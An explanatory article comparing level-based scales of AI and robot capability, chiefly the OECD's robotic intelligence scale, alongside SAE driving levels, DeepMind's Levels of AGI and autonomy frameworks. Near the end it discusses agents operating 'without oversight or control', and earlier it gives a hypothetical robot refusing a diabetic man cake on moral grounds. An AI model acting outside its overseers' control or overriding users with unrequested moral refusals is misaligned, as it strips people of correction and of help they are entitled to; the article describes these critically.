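# Level-Based Scales of AI and Robot Capability: What a Top Level Defined by Generalisation Can and Cannot Measure

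## What is a level-based scale of AI capability?

A level-based scale is an ordered set of categories, each with a written description, used to classify a system or the state of a whole field. Hotel star ratings are a familiar example. Since 2023, companies, academics and public bodies have produced many such scales for artificial intelligence and robots, mostly with five or six levels. Several reserve the top level for systems that can handle tasks and surroundings nobody prepared them for.

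The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published nine of these scales in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025). One covers "robotic intelligence". The OECD's expert group placed the most advanced robots of November 2024, such as autonomous delivery robots, at level 2 of 5 on that scale.

That rating means that these robots can work in partly known, mostly static places, carry out short, well-defined tasks, interact with people through minimal interfaces, and cope with some surprises as long as the task is familiar. The experts judged that robots could not yet reliably perform multi-step tasks or collaborate with people, as level 3 requires. The rating describes the state of the art for the field as a whole, so a particular delivery robot may fall short of it in some respects.

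A level's descriptor is the text that describes it. Descriptors usually combine several dimensions, which are separate properties that make a task easier or harder. The robot scale has six: how complex the task is, how abstractly it is specified, how much social interaction it needs, what ethical issues it raises, how complex the environment is, and how much uncertainty is involved. The phrases in the level 2 descriptor match these dimensions fairly well. For example, "mostly static" describes the environment and "little to no ethical issues" describes the ethics. A top-level criterion is a requirement for the highest level. The robot scale has several, including generalising across a wide range of tasks and environments.

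### Building a scale

The makers of a scale first choose the ability they want to grade. The OECD chose broad human abilities rather than the individual tasks that labour economists use, because a modern economy contains thousands of distinct tasks and most of them require several skills at once. Broad abilities are few, and they change slowly enough to measure AI against as it develops. Robotic intelligence is unusually broad even among these abilities. Cherie Ho, Rebecca Martin, Jonathan Francis and Jean Oh, who wrote its scale, take it to involve perception, movement, language, social interaction and problem solving together.

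The designers of a scale then choose its dimensions, and whatever they leave out can hardly affect a rating later. Elena Messina's manipulation scale, in the same OECD volume, counts time limits among the things that make handling an object difficult. But the six dimensions of robotic intelligence include nothing about speed, so taking an hour to cross a lobby doesn't lower a robot's rating, at least at the lower levels.

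The OECD defined level 1 as problems that AI solved long ago and level 5 as full equivalence with the human ability. Levels 2 to 4 mark what it regards as qualitative steps between them. The OECD acknowledges that current AI landed at level 2 or 3 on all nine scales because this method puts the steps already achieved at the bottom and the outstanding ones at the top. A rating of 2 out of 5 therefore does not mean that robots are two-fifths of the way to human ability.

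Example tasks make the descriptors more concrete. For level 2, the OECD lists medical transport robots, material-handling robots in factories and fruit pickers. The examples can also conflict with the descriptors. The OECD lists robotic vacuum cleaners as typical of level 1, whose descriptor allows for no contact with people and hardly any change in the surroundings. They may not fit that descriptor, since they can work their way around a chair that has been moved.

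A scale also needs a rule for how much of a level's descriptor a system must satisfy, and the OECD's volume contains two. In the overview chapter, a system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of a level. In the methodology chapter, AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the capability up to that level, although any single system may lack some. The choice of rule can change a system's rating. The experts found large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language because the models had most of what level 3 describes but reasoned poorly, invented facts and could not keep learning once in use. They got a 3 under the "most" rule. The "all" rule, read strictly, would have left them at 2 unless some other system supplied the missing parts.

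Some scales use numbers to define their levels. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numeric "gates" between levels. Its conditions for level 1 include a score of at least 0.5 for autonomy on bounded tasks and the use of at least three tools, with at least 60% success when conditions shift mildly. For level 2, "self-improving AI", the system's measured gain in capability per unit of resource must stay above zero for seven consecutive days. Two raters applying such rules to the same data should reach the same answer. Their agreement wouldn't show that 0.5 is the right threshold, and the paper allows tighter thresholds in particular domains.

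Next the makers collect evidence, which was scarce for robots. Ho and colleagues had few benchmarks (standard tests with comparable scores) for integrated robot ability, so they combined a literature review with workshops and interviews to build a consensus view among current researchers. Three of the four also worked with Stuart Elliott, the OECD project's lead, to organise a *Special Meeting on Assessment of Robotics Capabilities*, where a panel discussed how to assess robots "in the wild". For manipulation, Messina identified 11 benchmark tasks but no benchmark that covered levels 4 or 5 comprehensively, and the upper end of these scales relies on expert estimates instead of tests.

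The last step is to assign ratings. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists had worked with the OECD on the indicators, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The OECD settled the ratings that November, with a first update planned for early 2026. Very different machines can receive the same rating. On the social interaction scale, GPT-4o, then a leading language model, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, are both at level 2. GPT-4o is rated there for its strong social memory, and AIBO because it has a body and a basic identity.

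### Capability, autonomy, maturity and risk

A bare "level 3" doesn't show which property is being graded, and readers easily confuse four of them. The OECD's scales grade capability, which is what a system can do. Autonomy concerns how much a person must do while the system works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades it by the user's role, from operator at level 1 to observer at level 5. Maturity is how ready a technology is for use. NASA's nine technology readiness levels, set out in full in *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), grade it from the observation of basic principles to a system proven in flight. Risk scales sort systems by the harm they could do and so by the safeguards they need. The AI company Anthropic has one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which, as Feng and colleagues note, even "low-level autonomous capabilities"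 put a system in a significantly higher risk class.

Capability and autonomy are hard to separate because people tend to leave a more capable system alone for longer. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a decision for the designer. Their example is an AI agent, a program that acts on a computer to reach a goal, whose model, tools and task stay the same at every level. The task is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1 the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. At level 2 the agent drafts a plan and shares the tasks with the user, who can take over at any time. At level 3 the agent runs the project and consults the user about direction. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over. At level 5 the user only watches, although the agent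 is no more capable than it was at level 1. A program can also have high autonomy and little capability, such as one that can only call a calculator and does so in the background all day, unsupervised.

Organisations that have to approve agents have begun to make this separation. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework written for use inside a large enterprise, has one five-level scale for an agent's technical capability and another for the autonomy the company allows it. The capability level informs the autonomy level but does not determine it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades automated research by the degree of human intervention, and says autonomy should be reported separately from capability, reliability and risk. A system at level 5, the most independent level on its scale, may do trivial or mistaken work, while one at level 3 may find something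 important.

Level numbers do not carry over even between two autonomy scales. Feng and colleagues, who name the user's role at each level, put "collaborator" at level 2, while an earlier Google DeepMind scheme, which names the AI's role, puts it at level 3. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) tabulates the two schemes side by side.

A technology's maturity is different from its capability. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* gives the example of the space shuttle's fuel cells, which were at level 9. If an engineer had proposed a major improvement, the new design would have started at level 1, however much better it promised to be, and the old one would have stayed at 9. Similarly, a robot vacuum cleaner is a finished commercial product but is at the lowest level of the OECD's robot scale. Risk also differs from capability, because it depends on the setting as well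 as the machine. A medical transport robot and a fruit picker are both at level 2, but dropping a blood sample is more serious than dropping an apple.

### Where the idea came from

In 1951 Fitts, an early researcher on how people and machines should share work, published a list of what each does better. By the 1970s, according to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the popular view was that a system was either automated or not. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on the remote control of underwater vehicles, instead proposed ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, but Sheridan and Verplank had never meant them to. NASA's scale, which rates how ready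 a technology is for use in space, is slightly older. NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived it in 1974 with seven levels, but the levels were not formally defined until 1989, and a nine-level version spread through industry in the 1990s. Héder (2017), in *From NASA to EU*, traces how the scale then became, after various changes, an instrument of European Union innovation policy.

SAE International, an engineers' association, published levels of driving automation in January 2014 in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014). In the latest revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), they run from 0, no driving automation, to 5, automated driving in all conditions in which a human can drive. Scales for AI in general followed from 2023, when Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels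 of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Their scheme treats performance, generality and autonomy as separate axes, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). OpenAI tracks its progress on an internal roadmap of five levels, which starts at chatbots and ends at organisations, according to *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026). In 2025, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the driving levels to AI agents, the OECD introduced its scales, and Feng and colleagues introduced their user roles. At least three more schemes appeared in July and August 2026.

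### Order, reliability and validity

A level-based scale ranks AI capability much as a curry menu ranks dishes by number of chillies. Three chillies are hotter than two, and two are hotter than one, but the steps may not be equal. This makes it an ordinal scale, whose values support ranking but not arithmetic. The OECD's nine ratings average 2.4, for example, but that average means little.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated ratings, or ratings by different people, agree. Two cooks who taste the same curry should give it the same number of chillies on the menu. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning and use that people give to a rating. Ratings can agree without being valid, for example if both cooks are rating the amount of garlic instead of the heat. Validity also depends on the use. A chilli count that helps a diner avoid a hot curry would not help a chemist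 who wanted to know the dose of capsaicin.

"Reliability" has a second sense in this field, which causes some confusion. Lassiter and Bent use it to mean that an agent performs consistently over time and across repetitions, and the OECD means much the same when it requires a system to show a capability "reliably". An agent can perform consistently even when experts disagree about its level.

Makers of scales accept these drawbacks because outsiders can understand the result. The OECD gives this as its main reason for using five levels, since benchmark scores mean little to people outside the field, and even AI researchers find it unclear what a score implies for real-world work. Tony Strazisar, a senior NASA technologist, defends readiness levels on similar grounds, as a commonly understood way to explain a technology's maturity to collaborators and stakeholders. The number of levels is also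 a compromise. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, the enterprise settled on five levels of allowed autonomy because they were enough to show meaningful differences and still practical in governance reviews.

When outsiders can read a scale, they put it to new uses, and each use needs its own evidence. The OECD (2026) has since mapped its indicators to occupations and finds that jobs differ in the kind of AI they are exposed to. Systems that handle language and reasoning matter most for some jobs, and robots and machine vision matter more for others. A rough level is enough for a minister who wants to know whether robots still struggle outside orderly places. Comparing occupations requires a much more precise level, because a difference of one level, or a choice between "most aspects" and "all aspects", could change which jobs look exposed.

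## How does the OECD's robot scale define its top level?

The OECD's robot scale starts with machines that repeat one simple job in a place where nothing changes, and ends with robots that could help a disabled person at home. Higher up the scale, the tasks are longer and vaguer, the surroundings are less orderly, and people are more involved.

Level 1 robots follow instructions written in advance. They have no contact with people, and even a small change in their surroundings usually stops them. The OECD's examples include basic factory assembly and sorting objects in logistics.

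At level 2, where the experts placed the robots of 2024, a robot can cope if someone has moved the objects it handles or slightly changed the layout. Its task still has a clear measure of success, such as whether a hospital transport robot brings the blood sample to the right ward.

At level 3 the hospital robot does the cleaning as well. Robots at this level do tasks with several steps, some of them only loosely defined, and there may be more than one acceptable way to finish. They collaborate with people and can handle changes in light or weather, or an object of an unknown type. The OECD also lists robots that help assemble furniture and a robot camera operator that films by itself according to learnt preferences.

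Level 4 robots take on long tasks in which the right step depends on the circumstances. A cooking robot, for example, chooses ingredients according to what is available. Wheelchairs that steer themselves around obstacles and aircraft that navigate by themselves near airports are also at this level. These robots can make decisions in uncertain conditions. A person might still find a better or quicker solution than a Level 4 robot, but the definition of Level 5 does not allow for this.

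The scale's levels differ mainly along six dimensions. Task complexity, abstraction, social interaction and ethics describe the task, while environmental complexity and uncertainty describe its context. Abstraction is how much the robot has to work out for itself. For example, "get the ward ready for the night" is a more abstract instruction than "take this box to room 12". Ethical issues limit how a robot may do a task, so a robot that helps someone wash would have to respect their privacy. Uncertainty covers both the surroundings and the robot's interactions with them, such as whether a cup will slip from its grip.

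### The requirements of level 5

The level 5 descriptor lists about ten requirements in five sentences. It begins with multiple complex tasks in unstructured settings, which are places not arranged to suit a robot, such as a family kitchen rather than a warehouse with marked lanes. Level 4 already includes multiple tasks, so level 5 is harder because all the tasks are complex and the surroundings are less suited to the robot.

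Level 5 robots also have "highly creative goal-setting capabilities" and can refine a badly defined task. For example, if someone asks the robot to make the flat safer for their elderly mother, it has to work out that this means moving the rug and replacing a light bulb. Creative goal-setting might mean only this, or it might mean that the robot chooses its own aims, as at the top of the OECD's creativity scale, where AI decides what to produce, and when, on the basis of "intrinsic goals". A home assistant only needs to refine the tasks it is given, and its owner might prefer that it not choose its own aims.

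Adapting to changing conditions and learning from experience do little to distinguish level 5 from level 4, because level 4 robots also adapt to dynamic conditions and use feedback to improve. Even the robotic camera operator at level 3 has learnt a person's preferences.

Generalisation first appears on the robot scale at level 5, where robots "generalise across a wide range of tasks and environments". The OECD doesn't specify how many tasks this requires or how much they must differ. The phrase could mean that a robot must do well at many kinds of work, such as cooking, cleaning and nursing, in both flats and hospitals (breadth), or that it must do well at tasks for which nobody built, trained or tuned it (novelty). A company could achieve breadth without novelty by training a robot separately on a thousand household chores. "Generalise" suggests novelty, since a robot that has practised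 every task has no new tasks to generalise to, but "a wide range" suggests breadth.

Two other OECD scales are clearer about generalisation. Level 5 for vision covers every variation that a person might encounter, "both expected and new", so a system that copes only with what it has seen before does not qualify. Messina's manipulation scale rates robots at every level partly on how wide a range of movements, objects, surroundings and constraints they can handle. The level 4 descriptor explicitly includes the ability to generalise to varied objects and conditions, though robots at that level may need a person's confirmation.

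Level 5 robots also need advanced reasoning, common sense and "highly skilled social intelligence", which many people lack. The OECD defines level 5 as equivalence with the human ability, but it has not settled which humans to use for comparison. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the OECD's chapter on method, lists this as a problem to fix, because some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The manipulation scale uses "a skilled human" as its standard, but the robot scale doesn't specify one. A robot might therefore match most people in creativity and social skill and still miss the top level.

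The next requirement, that robots understand their limitations, can't distinguish level 5 from level 4 because it appears in both descriptors in almost the same words. On the manipulation scale it appears only at level 5, where Messina adds that the robot refuses tasks beyond its abilities, a condition Ho and colleagues leave out. On a strict reading, a robot that knows it is too weak to lift a patient but tries anyway would meet the robot scale's requirement and fail the manipulation scale's.

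At level 5, the robot scale requires a robot to make ethical decisions and refuse tasks that conflict with "legal or moral guidelines", even tasks it could do well. Laws differ between countries but are at least written down, whereas the scale does not specify who sets the moral guidelines. If a robot refuses to bring a diabetic man a second slice of cake, one rater may credit it with moral judgement and another may conclude that it has failed at home assistance.

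The OECD's example tasks for level 5 cover its requirements unevenly. Home assistance for people with disabilities would involve nearly all of them, while "Robots performing ethical decision making" only repeats one. High-performance autonomous driving in diverse and dynamic environments is hard, but it is a single task. Driving superbly everywhere would be evidence that a car could generalise across environments, but not that it could generalise across tasks.

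None of the six dimensions matches learning from experience, generalising or knowing one's limits. These are properties of the robot, whereas the dimensions describe a task and its context. An expert can therefore judge how complex or uncertain a household job is before any robot has tried it, but can't judge from the job whether a robot will learn, generalise or know its limits. This makes the lower levels fairly easy to apply, but the dimensions help much less with some of the requirements at the top.

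### The same requirements on other scales

Different teams wrote the nine scales, and some requirements for a level 5 robot appear at much lower levels on the other scales. The table gives the lowest level at which each requirement appears in the OECD's descriptors.

| Requirement | Robotic intelligence | Other scales |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | 5 | Creativity 3; knowledge, learning and memory 3; manipulation 4 |
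| Making ethical decisions | 5 | Problem solving 3 |
| Using common sense | 5 | Problem solving 4 |
| Knowing one's limits | 4 | Metacognition and critical thinking 1; knowledge, learning and memory 4; manipulation 5 |

The experts rated the AI of 2024 at level 3 for both creativity and knowledge. By their account, AI could already generalise in those fields, while robots were three levels away from doing so.

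Some of the gaps in the table have a good explanation. At level 3 of problem solving, somebody describes the ethical problems to the system. A robot in a home would presumably have to notice such a problem by itself while doing something else, which is harder.

The metacognition scale, which is about judging one's own thinking, starts lower because it grades the demands of tasks. Its level 1 example is a robot that has to cook vichyssoise, a creamy soup, for lactose-intolerant guests and tell the user how long it will take. The robot has to determine whether it can adapt the recipe, find the ingredients and do all the cooking with the tools in the kitchen. At level 5, a task may involve deciding whether to delegate it, improve one's own skills first, or abandon it. Every level therefore requires some self-assessment, but the difficulty of that assessment changes. The robot scale has only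 the one phrase, which appears at levels 4 and 5.

Other gaps look accidental. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* acknowledges one that concerns hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts. The knowledge scale places solving hallucination at level 5, and the language scale introduces critical thinking at level 5, but the metacognition scale places critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3. The OECD attributes this to different views of how hard hallucination is to fix, and says that future versions may need to harmonise the scales. They may also need harmonising on knowing one's limits.

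The mismatches matter more if people combine the scales. The OECD proposes level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. It considers Google DeepMind's definition of superhuman AI, a system that outperforms every human at every task, too abstract to measure in practice. The OECD's benchmark is more concrete, but a robot would have to meet at least three differently worded requirements for recognising its own limits.

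### How the OECD made the scale

Work on the robot scale was under way by 31 May 2023, when the *Special Meeting on Assessment of Robotics Capabilities* took place in London alongside ICRA, a large international robotics conference. Anyone from students to corporate managers could apply to join. Over one morning, Jean Oh led a breakout session and a group discussion, followed by a panel of nine that included Patrick Kyllonen, who later co-wrote the OECD's problem-solving scale.

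The plan at that stage was to set performance levels, linked to benchmarks, in five areas of robot capability: navigation and mobility, manipulation and dexterity, perception, communication and language, and learning and adaptation. A robot could then have had a separate level in each area. The published scale instead uses the six dimensions and gives a single overall level.

Most of the five areas have a counterpart elsewhere among the nine scales, such as vision for perception, but mobility has no scale of its own. It is also not one of the six dimensions, although Ho and colleagues count physical movement as part of robotic intelligence. A robot that can't climb stairs would therefore lose marks only if the raters treated stairs as part of an unstructured setting.

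The nine scales took five years to develop. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the chapters of the accompanying technical report. Some of the OECD's 25 reviewers assessed whether the whole framework was comprehensive, and others assessed individual scales in their own fields.

The evidence behind the scales varies a great deal. For vision, one exercise rated a sample of 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, many were at levels 1 and 3, three were at level 4, and none reached level 5. A second exercise rated 32 component abilities, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, using the literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers. Both exercises pointed to level 3 as the highest level with robust performance. Readers can therefore see roughly how far vision is from level 4, even if they disagree with the sample or the method.

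Ho and colleagues had much less to work with, although robotics has competitions in areas such as manufacturing, space exploration and human service. Their account of the scale in the OECD's volume gives no figures for how many researchers helped form the consensus or how much they disagreed. It is therefore hard to tell whether roboticists broadly agree on what belongs at level 5 or whether the descriptor includes a bit of what each of them wanted, though its length might suggest the latter.

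The OECD has since published a technical report on how it developed the nine scales. In it, the OECD also responds to early feedback from computer scientists and policymakers, and includes a draft scale for consciousness, which it had left out of the first release. The report came out on 14 November 2025 and is 243 pages long, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page.

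### The rating of current robots

The OECD rates AI at the highest level where it shows "robust and reliable performance" at a given time. In vision, for example, the experts knew of a few systems with some level 4 capabilities, but the OECD kept the rating at 3 because none of them was reliable enough. Similarly, a video of a robot unloading a dishwasher once would not change the robot ratings.

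Language, creativity, vision, and "knowledge, learning and memory" all received a 3. The other five scales, including both robot scales, received a 2.

The ratings describe the state of the art, so specialised systems can determine them. The OECD gives AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, as its example of level 3 creativity and considers language models typical of level 2. The rating of 2 for problem solving comes from older programs that follow explicit logical rules and are superhuman at narrow jobs such as planning logistics. Language models can accept a problem stated in everyday language, which is a level 3 ability, but the OECD found them closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle.

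This way of rating becomes awkward at the top of the robot scale. A hundred specialist robots, each excellent at one household job, would together cover a wide range of tasks, but none of them would generalise. A level 5 rating would make sense only if a single robot could generalise. The OECD's rule allows a particular system to lack some aspects of a level, but it is unclear whether generalisation can be one of them. The OECD does note that narrow abilities may not combine easily into a system with general performance.

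### Admitted limits and planned updates

The OECD released the scales as a beta version and acknowledges their weaknesses. Social interaction and creativity have no formal assessments, whereas language and vision have decades of benchmarks. Tests written for people, such as the OECD's own survey of adult skills, have occasionally been used to evaluate AI, but the OECD values them mainly as models for new tests. It also warns in its overview that many researchers may disagree with its ratings or with how it has distributed capabilities across the five levels.

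The OECD also wants to address the overlap between its scales. This weakness affects the robotic intelligence scale more than most, because nearly all of its component abilities have their own scales. Poor social skills, for example, can count against a robot twice. The OECD has also yet to account for multi-agent systems, which could include fleets of robots that share work.

Besides the update due in early 2026, the OECD planned to recruit a panel of experts and survey them every month about abilities that public benchmarks don't cover, on the model of a panel of economists at the University of Chicago. It also planned a workshop in 2026 to identify levels that lack good tests. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a blog post from the launch in June 2025, said that newer "reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o3, would have to wait for the update.

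The update seems to be behind schedule. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which was collecting comments in February 2026, still described the indicators as a beta version and listed updating them and linking them to job tasks as the two priorities for the year. The work on job tasks moved faster. On 1 April, at a conference session called *AI's Implications for work* (2026), the OECD presented a database of what the indicators imply for different occupations, and a measure of how exposed occupations are to AI followed in May. In June, the OECD's project page listed that measure but no revised ratings, expert panel or workshop. Tests for the upper levels will take longer, because the OECD planned to start developing new assessments only in 2027, after the workshop.

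## What do other scales ask for at the top?

The OECD's top level for robots combines about ten requirements. Most other scales have one main criterion, usually one of five: the system must work in all conditions, outperform people, cover a wide range of tasks, need no human help, or do the work of a whole organisation. A system can meet one of these without meeting another. For example, a car that can drive itself through any storm still does only one task, and a chatbot that can translate letters, plan holidays and write poems may need someone to check its work.

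The last step of a scale can require more of what the lower levels measured, or something new. Suppose a swimming school gives badges for 50, 100 and 200 metres, then a final badge for rescuing someone from the water. A child with the 100-metre badge is probably not far from earning the 200-metre one, but the distance badges are a much weaker guide to whether the child can rescue someone. If the top level of an AI scale also requires something new, a system one level below may still be far from reaching it.

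### Driving in all conditions

SAE International bases its levels of driving automation on how the driver and the system divide the driving while the system is switched on. At level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed. At level 2 it does both, but the driver still has to watch the road. From level 3 upwards the system does all the driving, including watching for hazards, though the user normally still chooses the destination.

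Levels 3 and 4 differ in who handles the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over. In a motorway traffic jam, for example, they can stop watching the road, but when the jam clears, the system alerts them and they must take over in time. At level 4, the system handles the fallback itself, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder, turning on the hazard lights and calling for roadside assistance. Some level 3 systems can also pull over if the shoulder is clear, but a level 4 system must handle the fallback without a person even when the shoulder is blocked. Clarifying this boundary was the main change in the 2021 edition, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

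The conditions form the operational design domain, which can include types of road, weather, light, speed and location. Systems at levels 1 to 4 all have one. A level 4 taxi might work only in dry weather in the centre of one city. A level 5 car has no such domain, so it has to work wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive, in any weather and at any hour.

The step from level 4 to level 5 therefore leaves the division of labour unchanged, because a level 4 system already does all the driving and handles the fallback. Level 5 changes where and when the system can do so. Below level 5, these conditions don't affect a system's level, so a system that works only in one car park and one that works almost everywhere in Europe could both be at level 4. SAE International acknowledged in its 2018 edition that the system's role and its conditions of use are independent, and that it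 had combined them into one set of levels for simplicity.

The top level was also a later addition. SAE took most of its scheme from levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published in 2013, which had no equivalent of level 5. SAE argues for keeping full automation separate because of what it would offer people who can't drive. For example, a level 4 taxi that stops at the city limits is useful to a blind person, but only a level 5 car could do everything for them that an ordinary car does for a driver.

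At level 5, "all conditions" means all conditions that a typical human driver could manage. The car may pull over and wait if a blizzard, a flood or sheet ice would stop such a driver. This reference point makes the criterion easier to understand than the OECD's "wide range of tasks and environments", which has none. A car that could drive on every road in the United States would still be at level 5 if its makers kept it out of Canada for legal or business reasons, because those are not limits of the technology.

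Level 5, the top of SAE International's driving automation scale, is also hard to test. SAE considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests that would settle a system's level, so the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do. A level 5 car that meets a road it can't handle does not automatically drop to level 4, and a prototype designed for level 4 stays there even if a test driver has to intervene. The user's role is also set by the design, so a level 3 user who falls asleep is still the person expected to take over. The OECD, by contrast, rates AI on what it does robustly and reliably.

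### Outperforming people

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems by comparing their performance with people's. At level 1, "emerging", a system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. At levels 2, 3 and 4, it must reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults. At level 5, "superhuman", it must outperform everyone.

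The comparison group is adults who have the skill in question. An AI that writes English, for example, is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. The scheme is more precise on this point than the OECD's scales, some of which use average people and others experts.

The scheme is harder to apply. Morris and colleagues estimated that DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, was at level 3, "expert", because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But most people can't draw, and the scheme's own rule excludes them from the comparison. DALL-E 2 also gave hands the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. Morris and colleagues cited these faults as reasons not to rate it level 4, but the same faults might also count against level 3, which requires a place among the top tenth of illustrators. They add that the system might have reached only level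 2 in practice, because most users struggled to write prompts that produced its best results.

The scheme divides every level into narrow and general systems. Stockfish, a chess program, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are narrow systems at level 5. A general system has to reach a level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. ChatGPT was a general system at level 1 in September 2023, although it was already at level 2 for short essays and simple coding.

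Level 5 on SAE's scale has little in common with level 5 in DeepMind's general column. Under DeepMind's scheme, physical tasks can make a system more general but are not required, so an AI could reach the top without being able to pick up a cup. A level 5 self-driving car would probably be at level 4 or 5 in the narrow column.

Each step from level 2 to level 4 requires a higher rank among skilled people, and level 5 requires outperforming everyone. Researchers can estimate a percentile from a sample of people, but to show that a system outperforms everyone, they would have to compare it with the best person alive. That is feasible in chess, which has a world champion, but nobody knows who is best in the world at comforting a bereaved friend. A system slightly better than the best human and one vastly better would also share level 5, because a system's rank can't improve once it has passed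 everyone.

Superhuman systems might also do things that no person can do. Morris and colleagues suggest decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals, and reason that a system with such an ability outperforms all humans by definition. A level 5 system might have such abilities, but the level doesn't require them. They would still differ in kind from what the rest of the scale measures, because a task that no human can do has no human percentiles.

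The percentiles are exact, but a rating in the general column also depends on a list of tasks that doesn't exist yet. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should be on it, whether any should be compulsory, and what share a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too.

### Covering more kinds of task

AlphaGo, which plays Go, and a self-driving Waymo car would both be narrow systems in DeepMind's scheme. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality is a matter of degree, not a binary property. They want to know how general an agent is because that affects how far its influence might spread. An agent confined to one field is unlikely to cause problems in several sectors at once, while one that works in many fields may also end up in settings nobody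 planned for.

Their objection applies more to DeepMind's table than to its definition of generality. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and a range can be wider or narrower. But their table has only two columns for generality, so it doesn't show how a Go program and a car differ in it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality, above a zero level for a system that can't perform a task in any field:

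- Level 1 is one specific task, such as a single game, with no ability to transfer the skill even to closely related fields. AlphaGo is here.
- Level 2 is a set of related tasks with a common structure, such as board games. They place Waymo here, because driving and navigating involve a bundle of tasks.
- Level 3 covers different fields that call on different mental abilities, such as language, logic and creativity. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both here.
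- Level 4 covers the majority of human cognitive fields.
- Level 5 covers every human cognitive task in every field.

Level 5 differs from level 4 only in degree, covering all human tasks rather than most. Lower on the scale, the criterion itself changes. Levels 1 and 2 depend on how closely tasks resemble each other, level 3 on how many mental abilities the tasks use, and levels 4 and 5 on the share of human tasks covered. To tell level 4 from level 3, a rater needs a list of human cognitive fields, much as DeepMind's scheme requires a list of tasks.

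The levels are also vague about how well a system must perform. Their names refer to "mastery", but ChatGPT-3.5 is rated 3 because it can complete groups of tasks such as finding information, giving advice and translating. The framework's other three dimensions don't measure performance either. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without direction, goal complexity is how complicated its aims can be, and efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings. A good translator and a poor one could therefore have identical profiles. Morris and colleagues insist on pairing breadth with performance because a model that can write code but often gets it wrong isn't yet general in a useful sense. Their scheme grades skill more finely than breadth, the reverse of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's.

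Both schemes' top levels require breadth, but neither strictly guarantees that a system can handle new kinds of task. A system could reach level 5 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale through separate training on every human cognitive task. This is less of a problem for DeepMind's scheme, which includes learning new skills among the abilities required for generality. Morris and colleagues argue that nobody can prepare a system for every possible use in advance, so a general system will have to learn. In practice, a system with enough breadth may also be able to handle new tasks, but only if training it separately on every task is infeasible.

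### Working without people

The same framework has an autonomy scale, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the driving levels. At level 4 an agent performs all tasks by itself in certain circumstances, and the person it works for oversees it in all others. At level 5 it performs all tasks "without oversight or control".

A scale's top level can mark a danger as well as an achievement. A level 5 car has no limits on its driving conditions, but its passengers can still choose the destination and ask it to stop. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's adaptation of the driving scale, a level 5 agent is entirely outside its owner's control. They say this is not a desirable goal unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning that it dependably acts as people intend. The top level of their efficacy scale, comprehensive control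 over physical surroundings, is similarly unwelcome, and they want the strictest oversight there.

"Fully autonomous" has no fixed meaning. DeepMind's separate autonomy scale also ends with fully autonomous AI, but Morris and colleagues take this to include knowing when to consult people. An agent that checks with its owner before selling the owner's house could therefore be at the top of DeepMind's scale, and would arguably fit there better than one that doesn't check.

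Two recent schemes apply the idea to robots. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the AEI Team, has six levels, each describing what the robot can do and what a person still has to do. At L0 a person controls every movement. At L1 the robot can perform single skills, such as grasping, but a person breaks the job down and gives commands one by one. At L2 the robot completes one predefined task in a controlled setting while a person watches, ready to take over.

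An L3 robot understands ordinary language and can do multi-step jobs in moderately varied conditions. Nobody has to watch it, but someone must step in on request within a set time, much as at level 3 of driving automation. An L4 robot carries out long missions with no one on site. It recovers from routine failures and recognises when it must stop or report a problem, which a person can deal with later and remotely.

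L5 robots operate in "unbounded open worlds". They have human-level common sense, apply their tool skills to new situations, choose what to look at, and keep improving themselves for as long as they operate. People give them only goals and preferences, which takes no technical expertise.

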